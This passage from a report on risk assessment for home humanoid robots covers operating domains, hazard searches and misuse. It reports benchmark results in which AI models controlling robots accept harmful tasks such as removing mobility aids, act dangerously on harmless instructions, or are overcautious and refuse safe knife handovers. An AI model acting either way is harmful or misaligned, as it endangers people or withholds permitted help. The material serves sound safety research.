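A walking-speed limit also helps only while the robot is upright. If a rigid pole 163 cm tall topples, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A humanoid that cannot control its fall could reach a similar speed.

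Physical bounds have failed if the robot hurts somebody while staying within all of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, mentions mixing incompatible cleaning agents, which a robot could do slowly, gently and with a very small payload.

### Skills released one at a time

Under this approach, the maker sells the robot with a few skills enabled. The maker assesses each additional skill and sets limits for it before unlocking it. The robot refuses requests that need a locked skill.

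1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights as functions that the home humanoid NEO has from the first day, and 1X promises that the robot's abilities will grow with every software update. To use staged updates like these as a safety method, a maker would need to complete a risk assessment before each release.

It would also have to define each skill narrowly. An "item" could be a newspaper, a kettle or a bottle of pills, so permission to fetch items leaves most of the original problem unsolved. 1X's *NEO* offers remote guidance from a company expert for chores the robot does not know. This may be useful, but it takes the robot beyond its released skills and relies on the expert's judgement at the time.

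Assessing skills separately is slow. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) evaluated three service robots, one for cleaning a park, one for cleaning a pedestrian underpass and one for helping visitors in a library. The project ran from 2023 to 2025, included six on-site evaluations and needed different measures for each use. A safety assessment alone should take less time, since the project also examined economics and the quality of interaction, but a home robot would need many more than three skills.

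Skills can also be dangerous in combination. Fetching scissors and opening the front door may each be acceptable, but the robot should not open the door with the scissors pointing at a visitor. Twenty skills make 380 ordered pairs, and longer sequences add many more combinations. Prather and Keller warn that validating a balancing robot for untested combinations of task, environment and inputs would be "at the limits of practicability".

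The method has failed if the robot does something nobody released, for instance because its AI model has combined existing skills into a new task.

### A list of exclusions

Finally, the maker can list what the robot must not do and leave everything else open, as in an operating domain written in permissive mode. In the manual or terms of sale, it prohibits the riskiest uses, places and groups of people it can think of, and it programs the robot to refuse any that the robot can recognise. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state that the four-legged robot Spot is not intended for use in homes or near children.

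Exclusions are easy to write and preserve most of the robot's versatility, but the assessor still has to consider every use they don't rule out. Doosan passes this work to the integrator. It describes its arm broadly, as a product for transferring and assembling objects, and excludes uses such as carrying people, medical applications and standing on the robot. It also excludes "use without risk assessment". In a household, where there is no integrator, that last exclusion would do little except shift blame to the user.

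An exclusion list is failing if each accident adds another entry. Such lists tend to grow even without accidents. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1. The 2011 edition listed no excluded environments, while the 2025 edition lists nuclear facilities, explosive atmospheres, extreme climates and several others. These exclusions define the scope of a standard, which many experts review, but a humanoid's maker would have to think of its own exclusions for every household that might buy one.

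### Two sets of limits for the example robot

An operating domain and a set of physical bounds give very different results for the same humanoid. The maker might write the following domain, in restrictive mode:

- **Places:** indoor rooms with dry, level floors, no stairs and at least 1.2 m of clear width.
- **People:** adults who have had a short briefing. Nobody under 16, and nobody who would need help to step aside, may be in the same room.
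- **Objects:** dry, rigid objects of up to 10 kg, at 5 to 45 °C. The robot may not handle blades, broken edges, open liquids, chemicals, medicines, animals or people.
- **Conditions:** normal room lighting, a working wireless connection and somebody on the premises who can stop the robot.

Alternatively, the maker could set only physical limits: a walking speed of 0.3 m/s, a hand speed of 0.5 m/s, a payload of 10 kg and a contact force of 220 N. These figures are illustrative. The table applies both sets of limits to jobs that buyers might give the robot.

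| Use | Operating domain | Physical bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 8 kg cartons to the shelves after the shop closes, with briefed staff present | Inside | Inside |
| Doing the same while customers are in the shop | Outside: unbriefed people, possibly children | Inside |
| Clearing up broken glass | Outside: sharp edges | Inside |
| Carrying a 3 kg pan of hot oil | Outside: hot, open liquid | Inside |
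| Unloading a dishwasher with a toddler in the kitchen | Outside: child in the room | Inside |
| Lifting a 4 kg baby out of a cot | Outside: person as load | Inside |
| Carrying a 15 kg sack of dog food | Outside: too heavy | Outside: too heavy |

The physical bounds allow the robot to lift the baby but not to carry the dog food, so they can't be the only limits on a home robot. The operating domain excludes the most alarming uses, but also much of what a family would buy the robot for. The maker could relax the domain, for example by allowing dishes but not knives. The maker would then have to show that the robot can reliably tell them apart in a full cutlery basket.

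### What makers declare

Makers of current robots often declare limits that are much narrower than their advertising or too vague to assess. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) state the limits for NEO. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, explains Digit's working restrictions in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, while NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Agility's wider ambitions. For the G1, distributors provide safety instructions (Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions*) and a brochure (W-Technika's *Unitree G1*).

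| Robot | Advertised uses | Declared limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | Household chores, including laundry and putting away dishes, as well as conversation and jokes | Personal, domestic use only |
| Agility Digit | General-purpose work, first in factories and warehouses and ultimately in homes and hotels | A work cell that people do not enter |
| Unitree G1 | A range of functions, some of them still in development | Research, education, development, demonstration or entertainment, at a recommended distance of at least 1 m and away from children, pregnant women, elderly people and people with reduced mobility |

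"Domestic use" identifies NEO's market but is a poor guide to its hazards, since homes contain stairs, stoves and small children. 1X also publishes specifications for the robot, including a weight of 30 kg and a top hand speed of 8 m/s. But its pre-order terms call such specifications "no more than a general illustration", so a buyer could not rely on them as limits. NEO's stated top running speed of 6.2 m/s (about 22 km/h) would put it outside the 2014 edition of ISO's service-robot standard, *Robots and robotic devices*, which excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X could solve that problem with a lower speed limit, but getting the robot to do the advertised chores may take longer. In July, Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

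Agility's Digit has the clearest limits of the three. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Johnson describes waist-high barriers that keep people and robots apart, and says that humanoids must be able to act safely near people before they can roam through factories, let alone homes. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics Sharpens Safety Focus* reports that the company is aiming for a full commercial release in early 2027 of robots that can work close to people. Agility can therefore advertise a broad range of future uses while customers still use Digit within narrow limits.

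The G1's instructions suit a laboratory better than a home, but even a permitted use can bring people too close. In December 2025 a G1 kicked an engineer while copying human movements, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). The instructions allow development, which includes testing the robot's movements. The engineer was evidently within reach of its leg, so the recommended distance gave no protection. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, another distributor, tells users in doubt to consult specialists, the manufacturer or the distributor before putting the robot into operation. This advice is sensible, but users must first recognise a problem that the maker may not have assessed.

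A maker can't necessarily rely on narrow instructions if it advertises broader uses. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a non-binding document from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, includes "promotional or sales materials or statements" among the information that determines intended use. If a maker advertises a humanoid for household chores and then forbids most of them in the manual, an assessor following this guidance should take both into account. Without any such information, the intended use is whatever people can generally expect, so a maker that says nothing may end up with the broadest intended use.

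### Whether narrow limits defeat the purpose

There is a good case that makers can scope any robot narrowly with existing methods. Fraunhofer IPA found no certified safety functions on the G1 it tested, but still considers a humanoid deployable after a precise risk assessment and with suitable protective measures. Digit's work cell is a practical example. *Physical AI* likewise predicts that the requirements for a kitchen robot will depend on its intended use and identified hazards, and that conformity will be assessed for the whole system under its operating conditions. On this view, a maker that cannot state any limits is not ready to sell the robot.

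Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that narrow limits remove what domestic buyers are paying for. A robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults, Lee writes, "is not really a domestic humanoid at all". Homes normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter. Memmesheimer and colleagues encountered a related difficulty in public places, because industrial test methods assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that, at the extreme, a robot could meet the safety standards simply by staying switched off.

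Lee is right about the product, but buyers wanting to use a robot in a cluttered kitchen does not make it safer there. The disagreement matters most for homes, where the maker must either sell a less versatile robot or gather evidence to support a wider domain.

The best starting point for the example humanoid is a restrictive operating domain, with physical bounds as a backstop. The maker can then release skills one at a time within that domain and use exclusions to help explain the limits to users. It could begin with the closed shop, where it can describe the floor, the cartons and the staff. It could later add customers, stairs or kitchen knives, testing each addition together with the skills already released. Memmesheimer and colleagues concluded that a shared procedure for choosing measures transfers between uses better than a fixed set of measures, so the maker could reuse its procedure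 for each extension but would need new evidence each time.

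## Identifying hazards when the tasks are unknown

The operating domain suggested for the example humanoid excludes children, open liquids and chemicals. Most families would want the maker to relax all three limits, but it must first identify the hazards those limits exclude.

ISO 12100 requires the designer to look for the hazards of every task in every phase of a machine's life, from transport and installation through use to scrapping. Much of this works for a humanoid robot, because people will unpack, charge, clean, repair and eventually dispose of it whatever job they buy it for. The designer can list the hazards of those tasks as for any other machine.

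The designer cannot complete this procedure for the use phase. Suppose a parent tells the robot to "clean the kitchen" and goes into the next room. To break this instruction into operations, the designer would have to know which surfaces are dirty, what is under the sink and who might walk in. In this kitchen, bleach is under the sink beside a window cleaner that contains ammonia, a portable heater is running by the table, a blanket is on the floor, and a toddler can come in through the open door. The designer knows none of this, and the next instruction may be for a different room, such as the garage.

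Without a list of tasks, the designer can look for hazards by starting from the robot's hardware, the commands that control it, or a general taxonomy of what can go wrong.

### Hazards built into the robot

A robot's own sources of harm exist whatever job it does, so the designer can list them without knowing the job. ISO 12100 groups its example hazards by type, such as mechanical, electrical and thermal. The designer lists every form of energy the robot stores or produces and every gap that opens and closes as it moves, then works out how each could injure a person and how badly. Each entry describes a hazardous situation without mentioning a job, such as "a person is within falling distance of the robot".

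For the example robot, the list starts with its weight. If it is built like a uniform pole, its centre of mass is about 0.8 m above the floor, and a fall releases 66 × 9.8 × 0.815 ≈ 530 J. That is about sixteen times the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 1 m/s, which is ½ × 66 × 1² = 33 J. A falling robot can hit anyone within 1.63 m of its feet, or further away if its arms are stretched out. A circle of that radius covers 8.3 m², about the area of the kitchen, so a toddler who comes in is likely to be within range.

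The designer would also list motors that get hot enough to burn skin, a battery that can catch fire, elbow and finger joints that can trap a small finger, and objects the robot might drop. This list is finite, and most of it changes only when the hardware changes.

But the list covers only the robot itself, so it omits the bleach and the heater. The designer could extend it to the room and record the heater as hot, the bleach as corrosive and the ammonia as an irritant. Even then, listing each source separately wouldn't prompt anyone to consider how two of them might interact.

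### Unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can identify possible accidents in which every component works as designed. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them. In the kitchen, the loss is a death or injury. One dangerous state is that the robot falls within reach of a person. Others are that people breathe a harmful amount of some substance, or that something flammable is touching a hot surface. (STPA calls these states hazards, but in ISO's vocabulary they are closer to hazardous situations.)

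Next, the analyst draws the control structure. The parent instructs a planning model. This model chooses each action and passes it to a motion controller, which drives the joints. Cameras and joint sensors send information back. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a similar division in Google's robot software, where one model plans and leaves the movement to another.

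The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways.

| How a command becomes unsafe | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The parent is in the next room and does not stop the robot when the toddler comes in |
| Giving it creates the danger | The planning model orders window cleaner onto a worktop that is still wet with bleach |
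| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The motion controller starts a step before the toddler has crawled past |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | An emergency stop cuts the power in mid-step, so the robot stops balancing and falls |

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The planning model may command the robot to use window cleaner because somebody else put the bleach on the worktop earlier and the robot cannot smell it. Alternatively, the model's memory may include the bleach but wrongly show that the robot has rinsed it off. The distinction matters because a better memory would help only in the second case.

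STPA replaces the list of jobs with a list of commands. The maker has that list for the motion controller, with commands such as step, grip and release, but the commands at the planning level are nearly as varied as language. An analyst can reduce many of them to "apply a product to a surface", but then needs to know some chemistry to work out when that command is dangerous.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype robot whose two arms support patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. It combines STPA with SHARD, which tests each service a system provides against five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Many of the hazards came from mistimed or premature actions and from misinterpreting the state of the system, not from failed components. The resulting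 safety requirements make the robot less dependent on people getting their timing right.

A home humanoid will probably have the same kinds of hazard, since it also works close to people who may misjudge what it is about to do. However, MammoBot has one job in one room, and the researchers worked out its procedure with clinicians and patient representatives. This gave them a stated use to work from, which the designer of a home humanoid lacks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study with a Unitree G1, also fixes the job in advance. The robot moves a one-inch cube between two workstations in a space of about 3 m by 1.5 m.

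### A taxonomy for generalist robots

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, start from the kinds of danger that a robot "that can do anything" would bring. They divide the risks into three groups:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as well as on the robot. Some are physical, such as collisions, falls and excessive force. Others are semantic, such as serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy.
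- **Misalignment** means that the robot's behaviour goes against people's values although the user meant no harm. The robot may plan badly, or it may plan well and act badly, for instance by crushing a bag of crisps while picking it up. This group also covers offensive gestures and longer-term worries such as robots that deceive people.
- **Adversarial actors** misuse the robot deliberately or attack its software.

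An assessor can search for hazards by asking how each category could arise in the declared operating domain. For semantic hazards in the kitchen, the assessor can ask which harmless objects become dangerous when put together, and what will still be hot, wet or within a child's reach after the robot has left. For misalignment, the assessor can ask what a user who tells the robot to "clean" expects but doesn't say.

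Sinha and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and expects it, without saying so, not to mix bleach and ammonia, which would give off toxic chloramine gas. They present this as a problem of user intent, but it could equally count as a semantic hazard. The overlap is harmless because it gives an assessor two chances to find the same danger.

However, the taxonomy is meant to organise research and doesn't specify how many cases an assessor should write or how to check them. Some of its categories, including rude gestures and invasions of privacy, also fall mostly outside ISO 12100's definition of harm.

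### The three searches compared

The table shows what a competent assessor would probably find in the kitchen with each method alone.

| Hazardous situation | Built-in sources of harm | STPA | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls onto the toddler | Finds it, with the energy and the range | Finds it, with causes such as a badly timed stop | Finds it as a physical hazard, without figures |
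| A finger gets caught in the elbow joint | Finds it | Misses it unless the analyst models individual joints | Easily misses it, because the category is so broad |
| The robot starts moving again as the parent leans across it | Finds the moving arm, misses the timing | Finds it | Easily misses it |
| The robot mixes bleach with ammonia | Misses it | Finds it if the analyst knows the reaction | Finds it |
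| The robot drops the blanket on the heater | Misses it | Finds it if the analyst includes the heater | Finds it |
| The robot puts dishwasher tablets in a low cupboard, where the toddler finds them the next day | Misses it | Misses it if the analysis ends with the job | May find it by asking what happens later |

This comparison makes the taxonomy look more useful than it is, because Sinha and colleagues supplied both the bleach example and the blanket on the heater. An assessor who had never read their work might not think of either example when looking at the category "semantic safety". The dishwasher tablets are a fairer test, and in that case the taxonomy only prompts the assessor to ask the right question.

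The methods are therefore worth using together. The maker can identify the built-in hazard sources and run the STPA of the motion controller once for each hardware design, then reuse the results for every job. When it extends the operating domain, it has to repeat only the search for semantic hazards.

### Why semantic hazards have no complete list

A semantic hazard is a danger that depends on what objects and instructions mean, not only on position, speed and force. For example, a robot can put a blanket on a chair or on a heater with the same movement and within the same force limits, but a hot heater can set the blanket on fire.

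Engineers can describe a physical hazard as a set of forbidden states, such as a hand moving faster than 0.5 m/s near a person, and use mathematical methods to keep a robot out of them. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define such a set when the hazard also depends on meaning, and infeasible to list every semantic constraint. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, calls these constraints "innumerable".

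A kitchen with 200 objects contains 19,900 possible pairs, and an assessor who spent one minute checking each pair for hazards would need about eight working weeks. Checking all 1.3 million groups of three at the same rate would take more than ten years. An AI model could check these combinations much faster, and most would be obviously harmless.

An inventory leaves out much of what makes objects dangerous, so a faster search would not solve the problem. It does not show who has an allergy or how an object has been handled. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid somebody has loosened, which makes some ways of gripping it unsafe. Shops also keep selling new products, and the harm may come long after the action, as with the dishwasher tablets.

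The kinds of injury are much easier to list than the ways of causing them. People get burned, cut, crushed or poisoned, and hospitals record nearly all of these injuries under a limited set of diagnostic codes. An assessor can therefore start with an injury and ask how a robot might cause it.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used images of real scenes and hospital records of real injuries to build ASIMOV, a set of tests for AI models that control robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes how they used text and image generators to turn this material into undesirable situations. The collection contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The model being tested judges whether a behaviour is desirable, and its score is how often its judgements match people's.

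The researchers also had an AI model write "constitutions", sets of rules to guide the robot's decisions. The highest score with these rules was 84.3%, averaged across a normal mode and an adversarial mode in which the researchers prompted the model to swap its ideas of desirable and undesirable. In normal mode, the base model already scored 83.6% without a constitution, so the rules may mainly have helped it resist the adversarial prompt. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first models in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, found that a model trained for robotics did about as well on ASIMOV as the general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

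*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with ASIMOV-2.0, a smaller and more carefully checked benchmark. One model wrote scenarios from 2023 reports in a US system that collects injury data from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Another model criticised the scenarios, and the first revised them. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the researchers discarded cases on which the raters disagreed too much.

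| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 text scenarios | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| The same scenarios | Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct at best |
| 287 generated videos | Name the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% of videos |
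| 164 images with stated limits, such as a maximum load | Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

These models were good at recognising dangers described in text but much worse at judging them from a picture and for a particular robot body. When the researchers switched from text to video, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. This drop matters because a robot in a kitchen has to rely mostly on its cameras.

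Scores have since risen sharply. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a new reasoning model for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post for a software vendor, repeats the company's figures. The model scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for its predecessor, and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, another vendor's post, identifies the instruction test as ASIMOV. The test appears to derive from the images with stated limits, although the cases may have changed since 2025.

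General-purpose models also did well on instructions (95.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol) but were worse at detecting people nearby (77.1% and 83.4%). Even a 7% error rate is high if the person is a toddler and the robot can fall. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury, so a humanoid's maker can't rely on this model alone to keep the robot away from children.

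The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The announcement included no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic.

The ASIMOV tests described so far mostly require a model to make a judgement, which is easier than completing a task safely. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models controlling robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, counts a run as harmful if it causes harm or creates a clear danger of it, such as by carrying a knife over somebody's hand. The models had no added safeguards in the runs described below.

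| Model | Harmful runs in simulation | Harmful runs on a physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 |

Thirteen runs are too few to rank the better models, because two harmful runs out of 13 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 45%. Some of the harm also falls outside ISO 12100, since a phone landing in a bowl of water is damage to property.

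The models did worst when the instruction was harmless but could be carried out in a dangerous way. GPT-6 Astra, for example, carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip on the way to a basket. "Clean the kitchen" is the same kind of instruction. Some models were also too cautious. On the physical arm, four of them never safely completed the tasks that involved moving a cleaver around a person's hand or handing over a small knife.

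Benchmarks like these measure whether an AI model recognises the dangers included in the test, but they don't give the assessor a list of hazards for a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, similarly calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because it does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

The assessor can still use the method that produced the cases. For the kitchen, this means collecting reports of kitchen injuries and checking whether the robot could cause each injury or make it worse. These reports mostly describe accidents that people cause, so they miss some of the hazards a robot creates. Somebody who mixed bleach with ammonia would probably smell the gas and leave, but a robot might keep wiping. There will also be few reports of a 66 kg machine falling on a child.

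### When to stop looking

The search for built-in sources is complete when the assessor has checked each one against every group of people in the operating domain. An STPA is complete, at its chosen level of detail, when the analyst has considered all four kinds of error for each command and found the causes of the unsafe ones. The search for semantic hazards has no such end point, so before stopping, the assessor needs some evidence that further work would find little.

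Statisticians have a simple estimate for this, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The assessor generates scenarios at random from the operating domain, records the hazardous situations and sorts them into kinds. The chance that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of hazardous situations recorded.

Suppose the assessor records 400 hazardous situations, 12 of which are of a kind seen only once. The chance that the next situation is of a new kind is about 12/400, or 3%. If 1,000 robots each meet one hazardous situation a day, about 30 a day will be of a kind that nobody has assessed. Most will end without an injury, but a maker with a large fleet should search for hazards for longer than one with ten robots, and longer still if the latest ones found could kill somebody.

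Another check is to have two teams search for hazards separately. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 36 and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48. Together they have found 46, which suggests that about two are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. Two groups of robotics engineers would probably overlook the same hazards, so the second team should include someone such as a chemist or a children's nurse.

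The accuracy of both estimates depends on how well the assessor's scenarios match actual use. If the assessor imagines tidy kitchens and the robot works in untidy ones, a low estimate means very little. Records from the first homes to use the robot would be better evidence, provided the maker keeps the operating domain narrow while collecting them.

If new kinds of hazard keep turning up, the maker should narrow the domain instead of adding to the list of hazards. For example, it could forbid the robot to touch any cleaning product except one mild detergent. That would prevent the robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, and from making most of the other dangerous mixtures that the assessor has not thought of. The risk of the robot falling on a toddler is a different problem, because the assessor already knows about it and would learn little by searching further.

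## Deciding which misuse to count

Even if the maker of the example humanoid allows it to touch only one mild detergent, some owners will ask it to use bleach. The assessor has to decide whether to count requests like this. Under ISO 12100, they count if they result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This test works much better for machines with one job.

### The test on a cardboard baler

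A shop that buys the humanoid may already own a baler, which presses empty cartons into a block with a steel ram. A gate covers the opening, and a switch stops the ram when somebody opens the gate. The baler's designer can go through the examples of misuse in ISO's second draft one at a time.

| Example in the draft | What might happen at the baler |
|---|---|
| Reflexes when something goes wrong | A worker grabs at a carton that slips as the ram comes down |
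| The path of least resistance | A worker wedges the gate switch so that the gate can stay open |
| Pressure to keep the machine running | Staff clear a jam at closing time without switching off the power |
| Carelessness, stress or lack of concentration | A worker starts the ram while a colleague is still loading |
| The behaviour of certain people, such as children | A child climbs in to hide |
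| An untrained person disables a safety function by accident | A new employee forces the gate and bends the switch out of line |

Misuse of a baler is fairly easy to predict. The European guidance in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* advises predicting misuse from past use of similar products, accident information and common knowledge of how people behave. Balers have been in use long enough for all three to be available. The list of misuses is also short because the ram only moves up and down. People can put someone in its way or disable a safeguard, but they can't make the baler do a different task.

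The designer can leave out the employee who pushes a rival into the baler, which is a crime and, fortunately, not readily predictable.

### When almost any request is predictable

ISO's examples apply to the humanoid too. People will grab at it by reflex when it stumbles, and children will ask it for a ride. But its users can also choose what it does, using ordinary speech. Sinha and colleagues point out that training robots to follow free-form instructions gives people more ways to abuse them. They expect everyday users to accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour through creative requests that the designers did not anticipate.

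Suppose the maker sells 1,000 robots and each receives 20 requests a day, or 7.3 million a year in total. A one-in-a-million request will still arrive about seven times a year. With ten robots, it would arrive about once every 14 years.

ISO does not specify how precisely the designer has to predict behaviour. If the designer must foresee the exact request, hardly any dangerous request to a humanoid will count. Nearly all will count if the designer only has to foresee the kind of request, such as "somebody will ask the robot to carry something hot past a child". The second reading is more sensible and matches what designers already do. For example, the baler's designer predicts that somebody will reach in without predicting which carton they will reach for.

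The line between use and misuse is also unclear. An owner who asks for a pan of hot oil is using the robot as intended if the manual says owners can ask for help with anything around the home, but misusing it if the manual contains the restrictive operating domain suggested earlier. The European guidance adds a category of "other expected use" for uses the manual does not describe but nobody could regard as misuse. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* treats foreseeable misuse as another name for the expected use.

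The label makes little difference to the assessor's workload, since the assessment has to cover both. Whether a request counts as illegal matters much more, because that can exclude it from the assessment.

### Illegal misuse and cyber threats

The second draft of the revised ISO 12100 excludes illegal misuse, then requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety. ISO explains that a security breach can trigger a hazardous event but does not introduce new hazards.

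In a technical report on IT security, ISO (2018) already regarded intentional abuse as outside the scope of ISO 12100, but called it reasonable for manufacturers to consider attacks on control systems. The European guidance makes a similar distinction, based partly on good faith. Departing from the manual in good faith, even deliberately, may be foreseeable misuse, but acting in bad faith is abuse, which manufacturers can generally ignore except in areas such as security.

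The preview published by Certifico shows that the third draft keeps the definition of foreseeable misuse word for word, and the draft's scope still includes vulnerability to cyber threats. It is less clear whether the draft keeps the exclusion, because the preview omits the clause that contained it and the list of changes from IBF Solutions does not mention it. Deleting the exclusion might change little in practice, given how ISO interpreted the existing standard in 2018.

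Taken literally, the exclusion covers too much. Workplace safety law commonly forbids employees to disable guards, so the worker who wedges the baler's gate switch may be breaking the law. Yet the same draft tells designers to consider why people would defeat a safeguard. Good faith is a better test here, because the worker wants to go home on time and means no harm. (The European guidance doesn't fully settle the case, since it also expects foreseeable misuse to be lawful.)

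For a humanoid, the exclusion makes the assessment depend on who gives the order. The designer has to consider the danger to a person in a bedroom if an intruder takes control of the robot through the network and makes it block the door, but can leave out the same danger if the owner unlawfully gives the order. The security measures that IBF Solutions lists from the third draft, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, would not help against the owner, who has the password.

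### Is a robot like a hammer?

The usual defence of excluding criminal misuse is that a hammer's maker assesses the risk that the head will fly off, while the police deal with assault. Almost any solid object can be used as a weapon, so a designer who had to consider every crime would never finish. Engineers are also poorly placed to predict crimes.

Unlike a hammer, however, the humanoid has software that must work out what the owner wants, plan the steps and direct every movement, so the maker can train it to refuse. In this sense the robot is an actor in the crime and not only a tool. The owner doesn't need to be strong, or even in the room, to commit a crime with it. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, point to the high rate of abuse that people already commit with the help of technology, and argue that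 designers should not ignore the likelihood of harmful requests to robots. Some criminal requests are therefore quite predictable, and the assessment leaves them out only because they are illegal.

Refusal is hard to rely on because many crimes consist of ordinary movements. Taking somebody's wheelchair away could be theft, abuse or a favour, and the robot may be unable to tell which. A cautious maker could produce a robot that won't pass anyone a kitchen knife. According to ISO, people have an incentive to defeat measures that prevent a task, so excessive refusals could make the robot less safe.

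The hammer argument works when the robot is just a heavy object, for instance when somebody pushes it down the stairs at another person. It is much weaker when the crime begins as a request to the robot, because the maker designed the software that accepts or refuses it. An assessor can test that software without predicting who will commit which crime, much as developers of general-purpose AI models already test for deliberate misuse. (Who is liable after a crime is a separate question.)

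According to IBF Solutions, the third draft drops a requirement to identify where safety-related functions are not separated from a machine's other functions. This change is unhelpful here because that information would be useful for a humanoid that uses the same AI model to plan its work and to decide what to refuse.

### Testing what a model accepts

Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots that were available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms and a voice and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot saw. They wrote 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away mobility aids, and added ordinary household and office tasks, such as making coffee, for comparison.

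Each chatbot filled in a table with one row per task. In one run, it graded each task's difficulty, from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In another, it also marked each task as acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers counted three kinds of failure.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks marked acceptable, out of 31 | Harmful tasks marked feasible | Impossible tasks marked feasible, over both runs |
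|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The "impossible" tasks were four of the harmful ones that no robot could do accurately or fairly, such as identifying criminals by their appearance. The researchers judged a system unsafe after a single failure of any kind, as engineers would if a critical aircraft part broke in one of its first tests. All four chatbots failed on all three counts.

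The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach. The chatbots were better at recognising a crime by its name than by its description. All of them rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The first column of results is the most useful to an assessor. Poisoning somebody is feasible, so a model that grades the task accurately fails the second test even if it would refuse to do it. Azeem and colleagues treat a "feasible" grade as a form of approval, which seems too strict. The test was also small, with the chatbots rating each task only once per condition. They gave their ratings in text, and no robot carried out any of the tasks.

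These results are for models from 2023 and can't show how often current ones would fail. The newer tests described earlier don't show this either, because Google DeepMind announced ASIMOV-Agentic without scores and RoboRisk counts harm from innocent instructions as well as malicious ones.

Azeem and colleagues separately tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for discrimination. GPT-3.5, for example, assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a manufacturing task. Most of these results fall outside ISO 12100's definition of harm, but they would matter to a safety assessor if the robot used similar judgements to decide whose warning to act on.

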